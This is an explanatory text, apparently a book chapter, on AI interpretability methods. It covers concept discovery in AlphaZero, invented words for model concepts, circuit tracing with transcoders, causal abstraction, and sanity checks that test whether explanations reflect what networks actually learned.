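Chess tests more directly whether people can learn a machine's concept, because a player who has learned one should choose different moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts in M − H and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

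AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers took the sequence that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search. They then looked for a vector v that distinguished the two in one layer's activations, by minimising

‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

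Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse sequence, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing this sum keeps most entries at zero. A vector of all zeros would meet the condition above, so v · z⁺ₜ must exceed v · z⁻ₜ by at least some margin. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the better sequence and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in the worse one. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0), so the concept is whatever the first unit represents. Unlike a concept activation vector, v requires no labelled examples.

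Most vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they collected other positions that fitted a vector. They then found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions, trained this "student" on some of them and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these learned the concepts more slowly. The teachability test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

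To test whether each concept was new, they recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The test is indirect, because an idea that players know but rarely use would also look new. It may also favour AlphaZero's directions, since the vectors came from its games.

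The four participants were current or former world champions in some form of chess. Each received three or four concepts, different for each player, with four puzzles per concept. The players first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

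| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with changes this uneven the standard error should be at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error implies.

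A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned to look for strange-looking moves in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, and also that the later puzzles may have been easier. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as the control students did. And because each player was given different concepts, no concept's result was confirmed with a second player. The study, which the researchers call a proof of concept, therefore shows that top players can come to agree with AlphaZero more often after seeing a few examples, but not that they acquired the concepts the vectors represent.

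No one managed to state the concepts either. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, but that description would fit many plans, and they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles correctly to solving two of four.

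### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose giving machine concepts their own names. Researchers who call a unit a "sentiment neuron" are likely to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word such as "sentiment-M" reminds them that the model's concept may differ from the human one. People can also combine a word with other words, which they can't easily do with a vector.

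To create such a word for a language model, they add a token w to its vocabulary and give it its own embedding. They then collect prompts that contain w, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust only the embedding of w until the model favours the preferred responses. The model's other parameters stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when w is absent.

Researchers tested invented words on Gemma, Google's open language model. One word meant keeping to a requested length. The test prompts asked for several hundred words, and Gemma never met their length limits without the new word but did so much more often with it. Another word meant variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Adding the new word made the guesses much more varied.

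Both of these words taught the model a human concept, but the researchers trained a third, "good-M", to refer to one of the model's own. They had Gemma rate its own responses and trained the word on the ones it rated highest and lowest. Gemma gave an effusive recipe when asked for an extremely good-M tiramisu recipe, and refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely not good-M. On average, it rated the two kinds of response 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively. The word lets people refer to Gemma's standard and use it, but they still have to work out from the outputs what the standard is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

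A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), reports what Gemma said when asked what its new words meant. One word had been trained on single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a different Google model, also gave much shorter answers. The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym because it has this effect on models but wouldn't suggest brevity to a person.

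They also trained a word for answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. People can define this property but can't easily say what such answers look like. Gemini produced them 67 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the word, compared with 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore let people use a concept before they can describe what its examples look like.

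### Will larger models converge on human concepts?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people still need new words for models' concepts because they can't follow why tiny changes to an input alter a model's output, and that the gap between human and model concepts will widen as systems surpass people. They are answering the objection that new words might be unnecessary if models were gradually coming to share people's concepts.

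Evidence suggests that language models converge on similar representations of concepts that people already have. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 67 language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", asked for the word, and compared which concepts each model represented as similar. The better a model did at this task, the more closely its pattern of similarities matched that of Llama 3 70B, a leading model. Llama's similarities also correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older type of word embedding.

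*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that models resembled one another more than they resembled people in what they associated with abstract words. The study asked 21 models what came to mind for words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into types such as emotions, social situations and word associations. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while the answers of two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. When the models instead rated words on named scales, their answers were much closer to people's, and larger models did better. The models apparently have much of the relevant knowledge but don't draw on it as people do.

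Both studies began with human words, so neither could detect a concept that only models have. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about very strong systems, from a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. The deeper layers may represent something new, or they may discard concepts they no longer need to choose a move.

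### Are long descriptions enough?

Another objection is that people can describe anything by combining the words they have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be true, but argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to build on. Someone who had no word for "house" and had to describe one every time would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. On this view a new word is mainly a convenience, but it also helps when nobody yet knows the right description, as with AlphaZero's concepts.

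The follow-up study measured how well descriptions can replace new words. For seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, it calculated how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0 per cent) towards that of the training examples (100 per cent). The new words averaged 92 per cent. Long descriptions based on Gemma's own accounts of those words did nearly as well, averaging 83 per cent, while the best single synonyms averaged only 39 per cent. For frequent use of the word "like", however, the new word reached 103 per cent and the description only 32 per cent. People already have words for all seven concepts, so the results are weak evidence about concepts that people lack.

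A description can also work on a model even if people can't tell from it what the concept is. The description for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, more than the new word. Its instructions to Gemma were to reply with random words or strings of characters, avoid complete sentences and perhaps refuse to engage. A person reading that description would be unlikely to guess that the training examples were simply incorrect answers.

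## Simplifying and naming at the same time

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 colour values, and nearly all of them change if the bird in the picture moves slightly to the left. A decision tree that tested nine of these values would be easy to follow but very inaccurate. The rule "red chest, black wing, no black stripe near the eye" is just as short and identifies a scarlet tanager, but applying it requires first translating the pixels into concepts such as "chest" and "wing". The explanation must also be simple, because nobody could follow an account of a model that involved a million named features at once.

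### A decision tree of image parts

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, trained a neural network and a decision tree together. In their ProtoTree, the network divides a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and describes each cell with 256 numbers. Each node of the tree holds a prototype, which is also a list of 256 numbers. The tree finds the cell closest to the prototype and calculates

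similarity = exp(−distance).

A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61, so the image takes the branch for "present". A distance of 1 gives 0.37, so the image takes the branch for "absent". After training, the researchers replace each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph so that people can look at it.

On 200 bird species, the tree was 82.2 per cent accurate with about 202 prototypes and classified a typical image in about eight decisions. The bird classifier that Rudin described, which adds up similarities instead of using a tree, reached 79.2 per cent with 2,000 prototypes, although it was built on a different network. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2 per cent, about the same as uninterpretable models on images of that size, but a user then has five trees to read.

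ProtoTree solves the approximation problem better than the translation problem. Its prototypes are pieces of photographs, and a person still has to decide what each one shows. One tree distinguished grey catbirds from black terns by a green leaf in the background, because most training photographs of terns had sky or water behind them. A user could spot that fault, but Nauta and colleagues also found that it was not always clear why the network scored an image as similar to a prototype, and that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes hard to interpret.

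### Replacing parts of a language model

ProtoTree is readable because its designers built it that way. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, tries to produce a similarly readable account of an existing language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts with the model's MLP blocks and leaves alone the attention layers, which copy information between tokens.

They replace the MLP blocks with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

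ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ,

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds what each of them adds at layer ℓ. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its prediction error was about 11.5 per cent of the variation in the MLP outputs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was about 21.7 per cent.

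When the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP block, errors in early layers affect later layers. On test prompts, the 18-layer model and its replacement chose the same next token 50 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives about 50 per cent as the rate for a full replacement.

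Other tests have given very different results. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used prompts from its own tasks, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier one. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image classifiers performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but worse when transcoders replaced all layers for every part of the image.

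### Making the replacement exact for one prompt

A replacement that picks a different token half the time doesn't approximate the original well, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves to each token from each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed in the replacement, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. Finally, they add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. If an MLP block returned 5.0 and the transcoder predicted 4.2, the error term is 0.8.

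The corrected replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt only because the error terms make up the difference. With its own error terms added, even a transcoder that always predicted zero would match exactly.

With attention fixed, each feature's effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a constant. The researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive an input of 3.0, made up of 2.0 from "Dallas", 0.7 from "state" and 0.3 from an error term.

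Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. If a path has three steps and errors supply 20 per cent of the input at each, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. On one prompt about telephone interviews, the graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

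*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for two small public models. A higher score can also come from using more features. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the design that predicted MLP outputs least accurately had the second-best replacement score of four. The researchers explain that it had more routes for influence to pass through, with 452 active features per token compared with 360 for the top-scoring design.

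### Pruning, labelling and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

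Researchers then label the remaining features, using the text that activates each one, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They group features with similar roles by hand. For example, in a prompt that the model completed with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers combined them because only the initial letter mattered for the acronym. Naming therefore helps simplify the graph, because researchers must decide what these features have in common before they can justify merging them.

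The labels can also hide what features respond to. A group named after Michael Jordan and other celebrities included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. In a study of addition, the researchers at first labelled some features "the sum ends in 5", when the features detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They found the mistake because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that isn't possible for most subjects.

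*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features. To test whether a named group's effect is specific to that group, it compares the group with random features, matching the number in each layer.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

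The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and another from "capital" to a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths led to features that promote "Austin". Direct edges also connected "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers tested this account by inhibiting groups of features in the original model, setting the features in a group to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals.

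They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital. Arora and colleagues also changed the model's answers to questions of this type by steering small sets of neurons, without a transcoder.

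In such an experiment, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the direct effects in the graph will appear. If "Dallas" feeds directly into "Texas", for example, inhibiting "Dallas" will almost inevitably weaken "Texas". The later effects are the informative ones, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

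For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and in the original model. The effects in the two models were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains of steps.

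### What frozen attention and error terms hide

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the published cases, which come from that quarter, are a biased sample. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Much of the rest is hidden because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It does not explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In another example, the model is asked which year the Second World War ended and chooses option B, 1945. The graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the right place in the list,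 but not how it recognised 1945 as the correct year, because that step affected the answer through attention.

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one case, the model refused a malware request disguised with odd capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. The graph showed features for refusal at the end, but nobody could trace what had activated them.

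Graphs that show only active features also miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote an "I can't answer" response are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar and invents an answer, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features were suppressed. The graph does not show this unless a researcher already suspects it and adds the suppressed features.

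### Reaching the same output by another route

A transcoder could predict every MLP output in its training data perfectly and still compute these outputs in a different way from the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated a failure of this kind in a network so simple that its mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, calculating each one separately:

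yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this rule. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input as a whole and produced the whole answer, although the original network has no special treatment for it.

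Sparsity makes the memorised answer attractive. Handling the repeated input correctly takes three active features, one for each 1, while the memorised answer takes only one. A simplified version of the feature shows what goes wrong. Suppose it adds

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input, it returns 1, 1 and 1, which is correct. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the original network returns 0.5, 1 and 1, but this feature alone returns 0.5 three times. It makes each output depend on all three inputs, whereas in the network each depends on one.

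Olah therefore penalised the approximation during training for responding differently from the network to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match on real models, where many features share the same neurons.

Cross-layer transcoders have a further incentive to skip steps. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in one layer and "Texas" into "Austin" in a later one. A transcoder can represent this with two features, each writing to one layer. It can also use a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer and "Austin" directly to the second. Ameisen and colleagues' training penalty for a feature is proportional to

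tanh(c × length × activation),

where length is the combined length of everything the feature writes, and c is a constant. If c and the activations are 1 and each contribution has length 1, the two-feature version costs 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. The combined length of two such contributions in different layers is √2, so the shortcut costs tanh(√2), or 0.89. Both make the same predictions, but training favours the shortcut.

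The shortcut needs a separate feature for each Texan city, while a single "Texas" step could serve them all. But the penalty applies only to active features, so a large dictionary can hold many shortcuts without a larger penalty. So it is unclear whether the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" come from Claude 3.5 Haiku or from the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk to get shorter graphs. On the 18-layer model, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this, so it is wrong on this point if the original model works that way.

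In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) later measured how closely transcoders follow a model's own mechanism. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. A transcoder with the same number of features and the same limit could in principle have copied one of these blocks exactly. The trained transcoder's prediction error was only 1 per cent, but its features did not closely match the block's neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest feature was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.

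*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders, each trained on a single layer of a language model. In the later layers, a large share of the active features, often more than half, were close copies of single neurons. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the paper compared how the transcoder and the MLP block responded to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that copied neurons had the same score on their own, while the rest scored only 0.05.

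Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the strongest neurons in each block and added a small trained correction. This method matched the model's next-token probabilities more closely than the transcoders did, but predicted the MLP outputs less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who used no such correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Transcoders were much better at isolating specific two-word phrases, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases separately. They also have preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders, in which the features that wrote most to later layers were the least like neurons.

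### Causal abstraction

A more formal test starts with a simple description of what a model does and checks whether changing the model's internal state has the effects the description predicts. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) match each variable in the description to a location in the network. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

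Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The proposed description is that it first calculates s = x + y and then s + z, and that it stores s at a location L. To test this, researchers

1. run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6;
2. run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations at L;
3. run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but with the recorded activations at L.

This use of activation patching is called an interchange intervention. If L stores s, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should return 9 + 3 = 12. If L stores only x, the answer will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network doesn't use L, the answer will still be 6, even if a probe can read x + y from L's activations.

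The network and the description could agree on one swap by luck. If each number runs from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them to test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the description fits exactly at 100 per cent and approximately below that. Unlike a surrogate's fidelity, this accuracy measures whether the description and the network agree after changes inside the network.

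Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a version of BERT trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One hypothesis was that the network first computes how the corresponding phrases relate and then uses the result to compare the sentences. BERT was 88 per cent accurate and partly followed such a structure, while an older type of network was 46 per cent accurate and showed no sign of following one.

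A variable may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, with activations

p = s + 2z and q = s − z,

and returns (2p + q) / 3, which equals s + z. For 1, 2 and 3, the activations are 9 and 0, and for 4, 5 and 6 they are 21 and 3. Swapping only p gives 14 and swapping only q gives 7, so neither neuron stores s. But s equals (p + 2q) / 3. If researchers change this combination from 3 to 9 and keep z at 3, the activations become 15 and 6, and the network returns 12. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses this approach to look for variables spread over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general procedure, which is to convert the activations into new coordinates, swap one part and convert them back.

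The Dallas experiment resembles an interchange intervention. If the model looks up the state and then its capital, replacing Texas with California from the Oakland prompt should produce "Sacramento", and it did. But Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying the activations unchanged, and some of their other swaps needed stronger activation. They also tried only a few swaps, whereas 50 states allow 2,450 ordered pairs. Testing every pair with activations copied unchanged could help settle whether the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" matter. If the model uses that shortcut, "Dallas" will still make "Austin" more likely after the state has changed, and some of the swaps should fail.

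## Checking that an explanation is not an artefact

A swap experiment, a feature label or an attribution map can look convincing even if it is unrelated to what a network has learned. A simple control is to run the same method on a network of the same design with random weights. That network has learned nothing, so if its explanation looks just as good, the explanation must reflect the input data, the network's design or the method itself.

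*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar control in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. They found parts of the brain whose activity seemed to predict emotional situations, because they had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, 10,000 tests of noise give about 500 false positives.

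### Attribution maps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this control to image attribution maps. They randomised a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the map for the same image after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images, so a map that reflects how images relate to labels should have changed.

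Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through the network, gave the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible when the weights were random, but the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who only looked at the maps could easily miss that the scores had changed. The outline remains because the formula multiplies each pixel's gradients by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A handwritten digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map of any network, trained or not.

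*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome also depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, maps for very different networks may all highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting the right object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for the random one. Failing the original test is therefore good evidence against using a method on similar pictures, but not against using it on all pictures.

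### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A second language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge which words in a passage activated the feature. As another control, the researchers gave the trained models a new random embedding every time a token appeared, so the input was pure noise.

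The labels did little better than chance when the input was noise, but with ordinary text, the labels for random networks scored almost as well as those for trained ones, especially in the larger models.

The features in random networks differed from those in trained networks, and many responded to a single token. A token usually has the same embedding wherever it appears, and random layers turn that embedding into a pattern that an autoencoder can still pick out. One such feature had "tasks" as the active token in all its strongest examples. Its label described a broader concept, nouns for responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional context, although the network had learned nothing about work.

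Heap and colleagues could tell trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. The experiment shows that a high average score for labels is weak evidence of learned concepts. It doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, and the researchers don't claim it does.

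In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, the features' directions kept their random starting values. In another, they could move at most 37 degrees from there. In a third, the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random.

| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Ordinary autoencoders |
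|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Use as probes | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each version still learned something. For example, a direction that starts at right angles to a feature and moves 37 degrees during training can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. But if the usual tests measured how well an autoencoder finds a model's features, these restrictions should have lowered the scores much more.

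Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of all the features, mostly the most common ones. These three designs still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

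### Fitting any algorithm to any network

When a variable is spread over several neurons, the result of an interchange intervention depends on how freely researchers can choose the new coordinates, usually a linear transformation of the original ones, in which they make the swap. This test can therefore be less strict than it seems, even though a random network should not respond to swaps as an algorithm predicts.

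*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the conversion can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. The proof's other main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

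The conversion can then work like a lookup table. It can identify both inputs in a swap from their activations, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and substitute activations that make the network output that answer. In that case, the conversion rather than the network implements the algorithm.

To test whether such conversions can be learned in practice, the researchers gave Pythia models sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the park, and Ben gave the ball to", which should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible enough conversion, even models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all, matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. In another experiment, a random version of a small network that compares pairs of inputs reached more than 80 per cent.

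The accuracy of linear conversions roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model. The flexible conversions also failed on names that were not in their training data, as one would expect of a lookup table. Researchers can therefore use only linear conversions and test them on new names. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which researchers may not know. Even linear conversions were sometimes more accurate on swaps than the network was on ordinary sentences, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

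### Explanations as answers to a set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats all these cases as problems of statistical inference. To look for an explanation, a researcher has to choose which questions it must answer and how much weight each one gets, which explanations to consider, and how to measure errors. The paper calls the explanation a surrogate, in a broader sense than a function that copies a model's outputs, because the questions can also be about what would happen if someone changed the network's internal state. The error of an explanation e is

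L(e) = E[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ],

where C is the model together with the inputs of interest and q is a question drawn from the chosen distribution. The true answer is q(C), the answer according to the explanation is Sₑ(q), and D measures the difference between them. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L.

When a decision tree is used to approximate the spam filter S, each question is which label S gives to an email. If D is 1 when the tree's label differs from S's and 0 when they match, L is one minus the tree's fidelity. If the questions are about swaps inside a network, L is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy.

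The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on chance. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and looked for parts of the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, because they deliberately made no correction for the number of tests.
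- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation under consideration fits badly. For example, no linear function of two attributes can reproduce a filter that flags emails with exactly one of them.
- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well. If "money" and a link always occur together in the test emails, a rule about the word fits exactly as well as a rule about the link.
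- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe detects an email's language in one layer, and the researcher reports that the filter uses the language to choose a label.

Larger samples reduce estimation error, and a high value of L reveals misspecification. Non-identifiability is easier to overlook, because L can be zero.

### When several explanations fit perfectly

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system small enough to check by hand. Adapted to spam filtering, the example is a filter with two internal units, A and B. Both are active exactly when an email contains "money", and the filter flags an email if at least one of them is active. A researcher tests whether a set of units is a circuit by switching off all the other units and checking that the filter's labels stay the same.

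A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test with zero error, so we cannot choose between the three circuits by using more emails or a better search. Choosing the smallest circuit makes matters worse, because it eliminates the circuit that contains both units and leaves a tie between the other two.

The researcher can distinguish between the circuits by switching units on or off. If the researcher switches A on for an email without "money", the filter flags the email, but the circuit with only B predicts that it will not. Suppose half of all emails contain "money", and the researcher tests the filter equally often unchanged, with A on, with A off, with B on and with B off. Each one-unit circuit then has an error of 0.2, while the circuit with both units still has an error of zero.

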